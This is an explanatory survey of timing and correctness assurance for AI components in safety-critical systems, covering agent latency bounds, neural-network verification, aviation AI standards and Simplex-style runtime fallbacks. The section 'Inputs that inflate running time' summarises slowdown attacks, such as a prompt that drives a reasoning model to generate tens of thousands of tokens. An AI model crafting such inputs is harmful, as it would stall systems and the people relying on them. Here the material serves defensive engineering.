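In *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices*, Swami (2026) ran an image-recognition network on the GPU and on the CPU of the same board, with each result due within 100 milliseconds. With nothing else running, the CPU took 14.5 milliseconds on average. When other programs loaded the CPU, memory, disk and Bluetooth connections, the average rose to 104 milliseconds, and one run in a hundred took longer than 165 milliseconds. The GPU stayed below 11 milliseconds throughout, but it also used different software and less precise arithmetic, so the hardware may not account for the whole difference.

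A modest load was enough to cause late results. With the cores 25% busy, runs averaged 33 milliseconds, but more than one in a hundred took over 110. The network's outputs stayed within Swami's tolerance in every test, so the device would have passed a test of accuracy alone. Running up to four other programs on the GPU made no visible difference. This is consistent with Martín and colleagues' results, because their networks ran as fast as they could, while Swami's ran ten times a second and left the GPU idle most of the time.

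### When the input decides how much work there is

Many AI systems save time by doing less work on easy inputs. A network with early exits stops after a few layers if its confidence score is already high enough. Suppose it takes 4 milliseconds for 80% of inputs, 7 for another 15%, and 10 for the remaining 5%. The average is 4.75 milliseconds, but the WCET bound must still be at least 10. Early exits save energy and free the processor for less critical tasks, but they do not make a hard deadline easier to guarantee.

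A neural network with a fixed running time may pass its results to code whose running time varies. An object detector typically proposes many overlapping boxes around possible objects, and a separate routine compares them and discards duplicates. Comparing every pair takes 4,950 comparisons for 100 boxes and 499,500 for 1,000, so the running time depends on what is in front of the camera. Limiting the number of boxes that enter the routine bounds the number of comparisons. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that limiting the number that leave it does not, because the routine has already made the comparisons by then.

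Running time varies far more for language models. They produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token requires another pass through the network. The model ends its answer by producing a special token. This is a loop whose exit depends on millions or billions of learned weights, and no tool can find the maximum number of passes by reading the code. Reasoning models lengthen the loop by writing out their working, often thousands of tokens, before they answer. An agent adds an outer loop in which it calls a tool, such as a search engine, adds the result to its text, and runs the model again.

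Ali and colleagues write the total time for an agent with K steps as

T = Σ (Fᵢ + nᵢPᵢ + τᵢ + qᵢ + ωᵢ),

where the sum runs over the steps. In step i, Fᵢ is the time the model needs to read its input and produce a first token, nᵢ is the number of tokens, Pᵢ is the time per token, τᵢ is the time the tool takes, qᵢ is time spent in queues, and ωᵢ covers the software that connects everything.

A bound on T needs a limit on every term and on K. The table gives a simple worked example that leaves out F, q and ω.

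| | At the limits | Typical run |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 20 | 20 |
| Tokens per step | 1,000 | 150 |
| Time per token | 30 ms | 30 ms |
| Writing time per step | 30 s | 4.5 s |
| Tool time per step | 5 s | 0.5 s |
| **Total** | **700 s** | **100 s** |

The 700-second bound is seven times the typical time. A better analysis might lower the bound for seL4, but it would not lower this one, because an agent that used all its tokens and waited the full 5 seconds for every tool would take 700 seconds. If the job has to be done in 2 minutes, a typical run finishes in time, but we can't guarantee that every run will.

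### What the limits cost and what they assume

The program that runs the agent can enforce the limits on steps, tokens and tool time by cutting the work short, just as programmers cap the number of times a loop can run. If an answer needs 1,400 tokens and the cap is 1,000, the text is cut off after 1,000. A reasoning model may use all its tokens on reasoning and never reach an answer. If a tool call reaches a 5-second limit, the agent continues without the result, but the tool may still be running and making changes.

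Lowering the cap on tokens per step reduces the time bound but cuts off more steps before they finish. At 150 tokens per step, the bound in the table falls from 700 seconds to 190, of which 100 are for tools. As with the capped square-root routine, someone has to show that the rest of the system can cope with the unfinished steps.

The 30 milliseconds per token is harder to justify, because it depends on the hardware and on everything else running there. Ali and colleagues calculate the minimum time per token for a model with 70 billion one-byte weights on one NVIDIA H100. The GPU has to read all 70 gigabytes for each token of a single answer, which takes 21 milliseconds at 3.35 terabytes per second. The stored record of earlier text adds about 160 kilobytes per token, so after 50,000 tokens the minimum rises to about 23 milliseconds. A guarantee needs the maximum time, which engineers might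 be able to establish on a chip with a fixed schedule, like Groq's. On a shared GPU, they usually rely on measurements.

### Deadlines taken from measurements

In *Agentic Driving Coach*, Prahlad, Fan and Kim (2026) built a simulated coach that uses a language model to advise a student driver and can brake the car itself. They capped each output at 30 tokens and had the model give its control signal before its advice, so a cut-off would normally lose only the end of the advice. To choose a deadline, they timed 300 runs of each model and took the longest time, which was 186 milliseconds for the model with 1 billion weights, 250 for the one with 8 billion and 613 for the one with 70 billion.

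If the runs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, a new run is equally likely to take any rank among the 301 and has about a 1 in 301 chance of being the slowest. The coach consulted its model ten times a second, so it would get a late answer about every 30 seconds. The next 300 runs have an even chance of including one slower than any of the first 300, since the slowest of all 600 is as likely to fall in the second half as in the first. By the 3/n rule, 300 runs cannot rule out a 1% rate of late answers.

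The runs in the simulation were not exchangeable with the earlier ones. Prahlad and colleagues report missed deadlines, which they attribute to the time taken by the rest of the program, a new request arriving every 100 milliseconds, and the model taking longer when the driver's behaviour and the car's speed were changing. The interval between requests should have been a warning, because if a run can take 250 milliseconds and runs cannot overlap, one run every 100 milliseconds is a utilisation of 2.5, above the limit of 1.

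There is a more basic problem with these deadlines, which is that they came from the speed of the model and not from the road. At 10 metres per second, the car in the stop-sign test travels 2.5 metres in 250 milliseconds and 6.1 metres in 613. The largest model got the latest deadline, although the stop sign was no further away. A deadline that supports the physical claim would have to come from braking distances and the driver's reactions, and the designers would then have to reject any model too slow to meet it. (The fastest model failed for another reason, since its advice was so poor that the car did not stop at the sign.)

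### How measured times go out of date

Measured times can be misleading even when the program and the board stay the same. Kang (2026), in *Edge-Inference Governors Need Memory-Clock State*, ran a language model with 1.5 billion weights on a small NVIDIA board under a deadline of 27 milliseconds per token. The share of late tokens rose from 0.83% among the first 500 tokens of an answer to 9.9% among tokens 1,501 to 2,000.

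The typical time per token had risen by only 2.7%, because the model had more earlier text to process. But nearly all tokens took almost the same time, just under the deadline, so a small increase pushed many of them over it. Kang allowed up to 2% of deadlines to be missed. A test with 300-token answers would have met that limit, with 0.9% of tokens late, and an engineer would not have learned that more tokens are late in longer answers.

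Memory speed, which also changes with the board's power settings, had a larger effect. In one experiment, software used timings taken at a higher memory speed to choose the slowest GPU speed that seemed fast enough for an image network. The network missed 25–28% of its deadlines. With new timings at the right memory speed, the software chose a faster GPU speed and the network missed less than 1%.

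When an image network ran on the same GPU ten times a second, 31% of the language model's tokens overlapped with it and took 42 or 43 milliseconds. The typical time per token rose only from 26.1 to 26.8 milliseconds, but 32% of tokens missed a 28-millisecond deadline. Kang's method measures the slow cases before accepting a deadline. The shortest deadline it would accept is 44 milliseconds, which 0.11% of tokens missed.

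Late results also came in clusters. In some of Kang's tests, a late result had up to a 74% chance of being followed by another, compared with 0.1% if they had been independent, and up to 16 came in a row. A control system that can tolerate one late result may not tolerate 16 in a row. Because the runs were not independent, Kang compared whole test sessions instead of counting each run as separate evidence.

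Kang says explicitly that the 2% limit is a quality target, not a hard guarantee. At 27 milliseconds per token, the limit allows about one late token every 1.4 seconds.

### Inputs that inflate running time

Ordinary test inputs show how long a component takes when nobody is trying to slow it down. Gu and colleagues survey attacks designed to cause slowdowns and report that a single harmless-looking prompt has made a reasoning model produce tens of thousands of tokens. At 30 milliseconds per token, 20,000 tokens take 10 minutes.

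Networks that save work on easy inputs can lose those savings. In some cases, a sustained attack raised their total work close to or above that of a network without shortcuts. The work of discarding duplicate boxes grows roughly with the square of the number of boxes, so ten times as many boxes can mean a hundred times the work. The answer may still be right, so someone who monitors only the answers may not notice the extra work.

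Gu and colleagues reserve the term "worst case" for a proven maximum, because most studies in the field only find inputs that need a lot of computation. An attack therefore gives only the highest value found so far, which a better attack may exceed. Attacks are still a tougher test than a sample of everyday inputs.

Averages and percentiles describe the inputs people have sent, so they may no longer hold if someone deliberately chooses slow ones. A sound bound covers every input, including hostile ones. If the limits in the table are enforced and no token takes more than 30 milliseconds, no prompt could keep the agent writing and waiting for tools for more than 700 seconds.

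How much harm a slow component does depends on how much time the rest of the system needs. Suppose an object detector takes 5 milliseconds and the system has a deadline of 100 milliseconds. If the other tasks need 60 milliseconds, the detector can take seven times as long and the system will still finish on time. If they need 94, a 40% increase in the detector's time makes the system late.

### Percentile targets in data centres

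Many AI agents use a language model in a data centre, where one GPU serves many customers at once. Providers state their timing targets as percentiles. *VelServe* (Datta, Khare and colleagues, 2026) uses a fairly strict target, which requires the first token to arrive within a set time and 99% of the gaps between tokens in each answer to be no longer than 150 milliseconds. The service counts as keeping up if at least 90% of requests meet both conditions.

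Looser targets are common, and they can hide long pauses. Some providers average the gaps between tokens over a whole answer, so a one-second pause among hundreds of short gaps has little effect on the average. Others pool the tokens of all customers, so many smooth answers offset a few that stall.

Even if late steps are rare, a long answer is likely to contain at least one. If each step has an independent 1% chance of being late, about 95% of 300-token answers will contain a late step (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). On a shared GPU, each step produces a token for every customer in the batch, so a late step delays all of them.

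The scheduler Medha fills each step with work until the predicted time reaches the limit. It never planned a late step, but between 1.4% and 4% of its steps were late because the predictions were sometimes wrong and the computer sometimes stalled. Datta and colleagues' scheduler leaves a margin based on how far its own recent steps have overrun their predictions, which cut late steps to 0.02% or less. At 0.02%, about 6% of 300-token answers would still contain a late step if late steps were independent.

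Letting some tokens arrive late is good engineering when a person is reading a chatbot's answer. Text that arrives every 150 milliseconds is already faster than most people read, a single late word does no damage, and a provider that guaranteed no word would ever be late would have to leave expensive hardware idle. Real-time engineers call these soft deadlines. Datta and colleagues acknowledge that lateness matters more for a speech synthesiser, because every late token can interrupt the sound.

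Occasional late requests matter more for an agent that makes many requests in a row than for a person reading a single response. If each of 20 requests independently has a 90% chance of meeting its target, all 20 do so only 12% of the time. At 99%, the standard that Ali and colleagues use, the figure is 82%. Keeping the chance of any late request in a 20-request job to one in a billion would require each request to be late no more than once in 20 billion. By the 3/n rule, a test would need 60 billion requests with none late to support that rate.

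A percentile target also doesn't limit how late the exceptions can be. If a robot depends on a remote model for its next movement and the target is 150 milliseconds per token, a late token might arrive after 151 milliseconds or after a minute. The provider would count one late token in either case.

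## Whether learned components do the right thing

A network can meet every deadline and still give wrong answers. If a collision-avoidance system has to issue advice once a second, a network that takes 20 microseconds easily meets the deadline, but the aircraft may still crash if the advice is to turn towards the other one. For conventional software, engineers support correctness by tracing each requirement through design and code to tests. Training breaks this chain because engineers can't trace the learned weights back to individual requirements.

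### Weights with no requirements behind them

The tracing required by DO-178C works because developers refine requirements until a programmer can write code directly from them. One of these low-level requirements might be to raise an alarm when two sensor readings differ by more than 5 degrees, and a reviewer can find the line of code that does this.

A network's behaviour depends on its weights, which nobody wrote from requirements. A developer can require a network to recognise runways, but cannot use that requirement to explain why one weight is 0.37 and not 0.52. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides from a joint standards committee, identifies this as a gap in current certification. People cannot directly understand a learned model's design or trace it to the functions the aircraft needs. A reviewer also cannot work backwards from the weights to find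 behaviour that nobody asked for.

Measuring which code the tests ran doesn't help much either. A typical feedforward network has one kind of decision, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The same few lines of code run for every unit, so a single input can often exercise every statement and both outcomes of the decision. Training does not change the code, so a network with random weights would pass the same coverage test. Covering every combination of outcomes would be more informative, but a network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

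Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) call some incompatibilities between traditional assurance and machine learning fundamental. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* makes a similar point about systems that gain their abilities "by learning rather than design", because the usual engineering principles do not guide their design. The conventional process can still work in some less critical cases. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have shown this up to level C for a few applications, such as recognising runway signs.

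Developers often choose learning because they cannot write detailed requirements. For example, no one can list the combinations of pixels that make up a runway. Aircraft collision avoidance is an easier case because engineers already had a complete statement of what the network should do.

### Networks in place of a two-gigabyte table

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers modelled encounters between two aircraft, calculated the best advice for each situation and stored it in a table. The system can report that the aircraft is clear of conflict, or advise a weak turn (1.5 degrees per second) or a strong one (3 degrees per second) to the left or right.

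The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, even after the designers thinned it out by a factor of about 180. According to Christensen and colleagues, a current flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a prototype with 45 networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. It takes in the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and scores each of the five possible pieces of advice. The system then chooses the advice with the lowest score.

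Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. If a network passed that many independent tests without a failure, the 3/n rule would put its failure rate below about one in 500,000 encounters, provided the simulations resembled real flights. But unlike a table, a network also accepts every value between the table's entries, so it could give a wrong answer between two tested points.

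### What Reluplex proved

Reluplex is a program that searches a chosen range of inputs for one that breaks a stated property. If it shows that none exists, the property holds for every input in that range, including those nobody tested.

A tiny network shows how this works. It has one input x and two ReLUs, and its output is

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

The question is whether y can exceed 2 when x lies between −1 and 2. A simple method tracks ranges, as value analysis does for ordinary programs. The first ReLU lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so y is at most 3. This bound is correct but too loose to show whether y can exceed 2.

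The tool can then split the problem according to whether the first ReLU is active. If it is active, x lies between 0 and 2, the second ReLU outputs zero, and y is at most 2. If it is inactive, x lies between −1 and 0, and y is at most 1. So y never exceeds 2. One split is enough because it also determines the state of the second ReLU.

Once the state of every ReLU is known, the network is just a set of linear equations, which computers solve quickly. Splitting on a ReLU means trying both of its states. Doing this for all 300 ReLUs in an ACAS Xu network could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, so Reluplex postpones splitting. It starts with values that may break the ReLU rule and corrects them one at a time. It splits on a ReLU only after correcting it five times. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs determined the states of all the others.

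They checked ten properties, some of them on many networks:

| Situation and required behaviour | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the "clear of conflict" score stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, out of time for 4 |
| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | Proved for all |
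| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Out of time |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Violated |

Reluplex also proved the other three properties, each for a single network. One of these took 50 hours.

These proofs are about networks that aircraft engineers wanted to use, but they cover only part of what the networks should do. There are only ten properties, while the table has millions of entries, and none states that an aircraft that follows the advice will avoid a collision. The 35 violations also show how hard it is to write a good property. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so they may keep advising a turn when the intruder is already far away. Katz and colleagues report that this was acceptable, so the fault was in the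 property rather than the networks.

Rounding errors could also invalidate the proofs. Reluplex uses rounded floating-point numbers because exact fractions would be at least ten times slower. It monitors the accumulated error and corrects it when it grows too large. Katz and colleagues say that this increases confidence but does not make the method sound.

### Why no method is fast for every network

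Katz and colleagues proved that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A claimed violation is easy to confirm by running the network on the input, but finding one can be as hard as solving 3-SAT. In a 3-SAT problem, each letter in a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C" must be set to true or false so that all the clauses hold.

A small network can represent such a puzzle. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The clause "A or not B or C" fails only when A is 0, B is 1 and C is 0, so the unit

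max(0, B − A − C)

equals 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. If the network subtracts one such unit for every clause from 1, its output is 1 exactly when the whole puzzle is solved. The inputs could also take values between 0 and 1, so a second output adds up

max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 1)

for every input x. This is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. A tool that can tell whether the first output reaches 1 while the second stays at 0 has solved the puzzle.

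A method that was fast for every ReLU network would therefore be fast for every 3-SAT puzzle, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. This obstacle is milder than Turing's, since a tool can always find the answer given enough time. Timing tools face a similar difficulty when they search for the longest path through a program, but they usually finish because real programs are seldom the hardest cases. Only experience can show whether the same is true of real networks.

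### Verification tools in 2025 and 2026

An annual competition compares the leading tools on the same questions and on hardware of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of questions. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 tools. The best tools track ranges on a graphics processor and split the problem when the ranges are too loose, as in the example with two ReLUs, but with much tighter ranges.

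The competition's standard tests now include 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of 116 seconds each. The original checks took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the main part of the 2026 competition, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 questions, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a violation in the other 1,182.

Image networks are still difficult to verify. In one set of tests, the verification tool α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds per question to decide whether small changes to an image could alter a network's answer. It ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 questions overall, and on 14% of the questions about one of the six networks. The developers had trained these networks to make such proofs easier, which probably reduced their accuracy somewhat. One network classified 84% of small test pictures correctly, and for 66% of the pictures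 the tool could also prove that no change of up to 2 brightness levels out of 255 would alter the correct answer. For another network of the same design, tested with changes of up to 8 levels, the figures were 57% and 35%.

Such a proof covers only slight variations of one picture. It cannot show that the network will recognise a runway in a new photograph, because no one has a formula that determines which photographs contain runways.

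In the competition's language test, one network turns a sentence into 30 numbers. A much smaller network, with 128 hidden units, uses those numbers to classify the sentence, for example as a question about whether the user is talking to a robot. The proof covers a range of those numbers, but nobody has proved that every rewording of the sentence falls within that range.

The tools can be wrong. Eight of the 13 gave at least one incorrect answer or claimed a violation without a valid example. The worst was an early prototype with 955 such results, but NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94, and even α,β-CROWN had one. Vibecheck, which came second, was "vibe-coded", meaning its developers had AI write the code from plain-language instructions. It is not on the list of tools with incorrect results.

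The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. If one tool reports a proof and another finds a violation, they check the second tool's example by running the network on it. A false proof may go unnoticed if no tool finds a violation. Some tests therefore contain deliberately hidden violations, and others encode 3-SAT puzzles with known answers. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check. This would also help certifiers, who could rely on the checker instead of a large, complicated verifier.

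### Checking every input

If the inputs form a finite grid and someone knows the right answer at every point, engineers can test every input. A Safety Net, which combines a network with a small table, is based on this idea. Christensen and colleagues tested it in August 2026 on HCAS, a simplified open-source version of the ACAS Xu system.

HCAS is divided into 40 subsystems, one for each combination of eight time values and five previous pieces of advice. Each subsystem has 53,792 grid points, covering all combinations of 32 distances, 41 bearings and 41 headings. Christensen and colleagues trained a network on all the points, then compared its answer at every point with the original table. Wherever the network was wrong, they stored the right answer in a small table. In operation, the system checks this small table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry.

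On average, the networks gave the right answer at 99.65% of the points, leaving about 190 corrections per subsystem. With these corrections, the combined system agrees with the original table at every grid point. A less accurate network would need a larger table of corrections, but the combined system would be just as reliable. The networks can be tested on their own training data because there are no other examples, so memorisation is the goal. This is normally poor practice because a network that has memorised its examples may fail on new ones.

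Christensen and colleagues state that the guarantee covers only the grid. The system moves each real situation to the nearest grid point before looking up the answer. If the 41 bearings are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, so the system may be wrong about the direction of the other aircraft by up to 4.5 degrees, or almost 800 feet to one side at a distance of 10,000 feet. The advice would be right for the grid point but might not be the best for the real position. Another team had earlier proved agreement across continuous regions, but only for one time value and fixed speeds. If the original table contains bad advice, a Safety Net will also reproduce it.

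The memory saving is less convincing than the checking. The 40 subsystems take 4.8 megabytes in total, and a similar system for vertical manoeuvres takes 223. Christensen and colleagues compare these figures with at least 4 gigabytes for a system that uses only tables, but those tables cover a much more detailed grid. Storing the best advice at each point of their own grids, at one byte per point, would take only about 2 megabytes for the horizontal system and 35 for the vertical one. They estimate that more compact storage would reduce their vertical system to about 20 megabytes, a modest saving compared with 35.

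The horizontal system took an average of 20 microseconds per answer on a fast desktop computer, and the vertical one took 46. Christensen and colleagues conclude that both are easily fast enough to give advice once a second. These averages are not WCET bounds. They come from 5,000 samples per subsystem, and the aircraft's own processor would be slower and might be running other programs. The search through the table also takes longer for some inputs than for others, and an average doesn't show the longest time.

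A sound bound should still be achievable, because the networks do the same amount of computation for every input and the size of each table is known. The vertical system stores about 90,000 corrections per subsystem. Even if the search compared the input with all of them, at a microsecond per comparison, it would finish in less than a tenth of a second.

Checking every point is also practical on a much larger grid. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full ACAS Xu system would have about 1.2 billion points per subsystem. At 20 microseconds per point, a computer could check a subsystem in under seven hours.

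Camera images and text messages have too many possible forms to check one by one. A colour image of only 52 by 52 pixels contains 8,112 numbers. If each has 256 possible values, there are more than 10¹⁹⁵⁰⁰ possible images. A message of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁹⁴ possible forms. Even with unlimited computing power, engineers would need to know the right answer for every input. The designers of ACAS Xu could calculate it from a model of two aircraft, but no such model exists for everything a camera might record or a person might write.

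### EASA's learning assurance and its first proposed rules

When engineers cannot check a network on every input, they need other grounds for trusting it. EASA set out its approach, called learning assurance, in a concept paper whose second issue appeared in March 2024. Because no one can trace the network's weights to requirements, developers have to show that they chose the data properly, controlled the training and tested the result.

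Developers first define the conditions in which the system will operate, such as weather, altitude and types of runway. They then show that their data is correct and represents those conditions. After training, they test the model against its requirements and check that small changes in the input do not cause large changes in the output. They repeat these checks once the model is running in its final form, because converting it for the aircraft's computer could change its outputs.

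Developers must also establish an upper bound on how much worse the model could perform on new data than on the data they used to develop it. Christensen and colleagues report that, according to EASA's paper, the bounds available from theory are usually too loose for large networks. A Safety Net avoids this problem because no valid input is new, so its developers can meet the objective exactly. Developers of a camera system have to rely mainly on tests.

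The 2024 paper is early guidance, not a regulation. EASA published its first proposed AI rules on 10 November 2025, partly in response to the European Union's AI Act. EASA describes them as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it hopes to extend to more areas of aviation later. They cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work with them. Public comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not yet responded to them, according to Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general rules to specific areas of aviation.

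In June 2026, EASA also released Proposed Issue 3 of its concept paper. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and facts. It also covers advanced automation, where the person responsible may be elsewhere or not present at all. The consultation ended on 12 August, but in early December EASA still called the document a proposal.

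These additions make assurance more important. A pilot may notice bad advice and ignore it, but when no person is present, the system needs some other protection against a wrong answer.

### A joint standard, still in draft

The aviation industry is writing its own standard for AI, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, which publishes the American version, has worked on it since 2019. The committee first worked out why existing standards could not be relied on for AI, in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*. *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates* (Pai, 2023) explains that the committee hopes regulators will accept the new standard as a way to comply with their rules, as they already do with DO-178C.

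The standard, ED-324, is late. The first ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December.

According to the committee's 2025 slides, the standard's first issue covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, and only models that do not change after deployment. Developers cannot use it for anything above level C, the level at which the worst effect of an error is "major". Christensen and colleagues warn that wrong advice from a collision-avoidance system could be catastrophic, and a network whose errors could have that effect would be outside the standard. Most agents built around language models would also be outside it, because developers usually train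 them partly by reinforcement learning. A study of what the standard would need for reinforcement learning is due by the middle of 2027.

### Process or proof

There is a good case that the new rules fill the gap. Like DO-178C, they rely on evidence of how developers worked, but they also cover the choice of data and the training, which now determine behaviour. For example, a developer who has no night-time pictures of runways should discover this before the aircraft flies at night. The rules also allow proof where it is possible. Christensen and colleagues argue that checking every grid point satisfies EASA's objectives for testing a model against its requirements more completely than checking a sample could.

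Critics can reply that the resemblance to DO-178C is superficial. In conventional software, each step of the process produces something that a reviewer can read and check against the previous step. A reviewer can't read a network's weights this way, even with good records of the data and training, so a careful team can follow every step and still produce a network with a dangerous flaw. The new process also lacks the years of experience behind DO-178C.

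The committee's slides add to this concern by stating that "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". If the evidence for safety is a measured error rate, it has the usual weaknesses of testing. *Guidelines for Space, Earth Observation, and AAM AI-based Solution Development* (Neophytides, 2026), written with a researcher at Boeing, concludes that good performance is not enough without other safeguards, including traceability and a predictable fallback.

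These objections are more serious the rarer failures have to be. Aviation authorities commonly want major failures to occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. By the 3/n rule, 300,000 hours without a failure would support that figure. A hundred simulators could together run that many hours in about four months, though the result would depend on how accurate the simulations were. Catastrophic failures should be 10,000 times rarer, far too rare for such testing to confirm.

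The limit at level C is therefore sensible. A well-run process and extensive tests can provide roughly as much evidence as the risk requires below that limit but not above it, where developers need either a proof about the network, as in the ACAS Xu work, or a design that keeps the aircraft safe even when the network is wrong.

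## Protecting a system from a component that has not been proved

Engineers who cannot prove that a component is safe can instead limit the harm it can do. Lui Sha described a general way to do this in his 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity".

Sha's later summary, *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008), illustrates the idea with two sorting programs: a fast one that nobody can prove correct, and bubble sort, which is slow but has been proved correct. The fast program has a time limit and may rearrange the items in a list but not add, remove or change any. A checker then goes through the list once to make sure it is in order. If the fast program is late or wrong, bubble sort sorts the list instead. The list always ends up correctly sorted, even if a person takes the place of the fast program.

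The deadline has to allow for both attempts. If the fast program can take up to 1 millisecond, the check 0.1 and bubble sort 10, the bound for the whole system is 11.1 milliseconds. The unproved program usually makes the system faster, but the bound is slightly worse than for bubble sort alone.

### The Simplex architecture

When a program steers a vehicle, there is often no quick way to tell whether a command is correct. Sha's Simplex architecture instead checks whether the system could still recover after carrying it out. An advanced controller, which may be a neural network, is normally in charge, while a simple controller that engineers have proved safe stands by. The engineers also work out the recoverable region, the set of states from which the simple controller can always keep the system safe. At regular intervals, a monitor predicts where the advanced controller's next command would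 take the system. The command goes through if the predicted state is in the recoverable region; otherwise, the simple controller takes over.

The recoverable region leaves out some states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not crashed, but no controller can stop it in time. For a car at distance d from a wall, with speed v and brakes that slow it at a rate a, the recoverable region is

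v² ≤ 2ad.

To prove this, let B = v² − 2ad. For every metre the car travels while braking, v² and 2ad both fall by 2a, so B stays the same. If B is zero or less when braking starts, it is still zero or less if the car reaches the wall. At the wall d is zero, so B equals v², and v must be zero too. A function like B is called a barrier certificate, and Yang, Islam and colleagues use such functions to find recoverable regions for Simplex designs.

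This proof depends on the brakes and the wall but not on the advanced controller, so developers can retrain or replace that controller without repeating the proof. This is a great advantage over methods that examine the network itself.

Sha gives a practical example, the Boeing 777, which has two sets of flight control software. The normal software is new and complex. The other uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years by 2008. The normal software should keep the aircraft in conditions that the older laws can handle.

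Sometimes engineers cannot prove the backup controller either. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace that proof. As Hobbs and colleagues describe the method, the backup controller keeps proposing complete paths to a safe holding pattern, such as circling, and the monitor checks each one. If a new path fails the check, the system follows the last one that passed. The monitor still needs an accurate model of how the vehicle moves.

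### How much warning the fallback needs

A fallback works only if it finishes before the harm occurs. The condition is

time to detect + time to switch + time to recover < time left before harm.

Suppose a delivery robot must stop before a gate opens and people cross its path. The monitor checks for danger every 100 milliseconds and takes up to 30 milliseconds to decide and switch, and the robot needs up to 2 seconds to brake. Danger may arise just after a check, in which case the monitor won't detect it for another 100 milliseconds. The robot therefore needs more than 0.1 + 0.03 + 2 = 2.13 seconds of warning.

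For a stationary obstacle, this condition is stricter than necessary, because braking delays the impact. A car that brakes to a stop from 16 metres per second in 2 seconds covers about 2 metres before braking starts and 16 while braking. It needs just over 18 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in 1.13 seconds at its initial speed.

Every term on the left has to be an upper bound. The monitor and the simple controller are small programs with bounded loops, so engineers can apply ordinary timing analysis and scheduling methods to them. Engineers also have to keep the unproved component from interfering with either program. If the monitor shares memory with a large neural network and slows from 30 milliseconds to 300, the robot needs 2.4 seconds of warning. Sha therefore asks engineers to verify that the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller, and that the simple controller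 runs on time and works despite the faults they have allowed for.

Recovery also needs a deadline. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (Adhikary and Dey, 2026) reports that existing methods for designing backup controllers set none, so they guarantee only that the system recovers eventually. Adhikary and Dey build the deadline into the design using a Lyapunov function V, which measures how far the system is from its target. They require V to shrink by at least a fraction α at every step.

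Suppose V is the square of the deviation, and the controller has 2 seconds, or 20 steps of 100 milliseconds, to reduce the deviation to 2% of its starting value. V must then fall to 0.0004 of its starting value, so

α ≥ 1 − 0.0004^(1/20) ≈ 0.32.

The controller has to reduce V by about a third at every step. Adhikary and Dey design their controllers for a linear approximation of the system around one operating point, so the recovery deadline is only as reliable as that approximation.

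### An F-16 that saved its pilot

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived more than 9,000 feet in less than 10 seconds. The instructor, in another aircraft, radioed the student to recover. At about the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it out of the dive, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The aircraft had been falling at more than 900 feet per second, so a recovery that began three and a half seconds later would have been too late.

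Auto GCAS is a Simplex design in which the pilot is the unproved controller. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled level and pulled up now, and compares this path with a terrain map. When the path comes too close to the ground, the system takes over and keeps control until the aircraft is clear.

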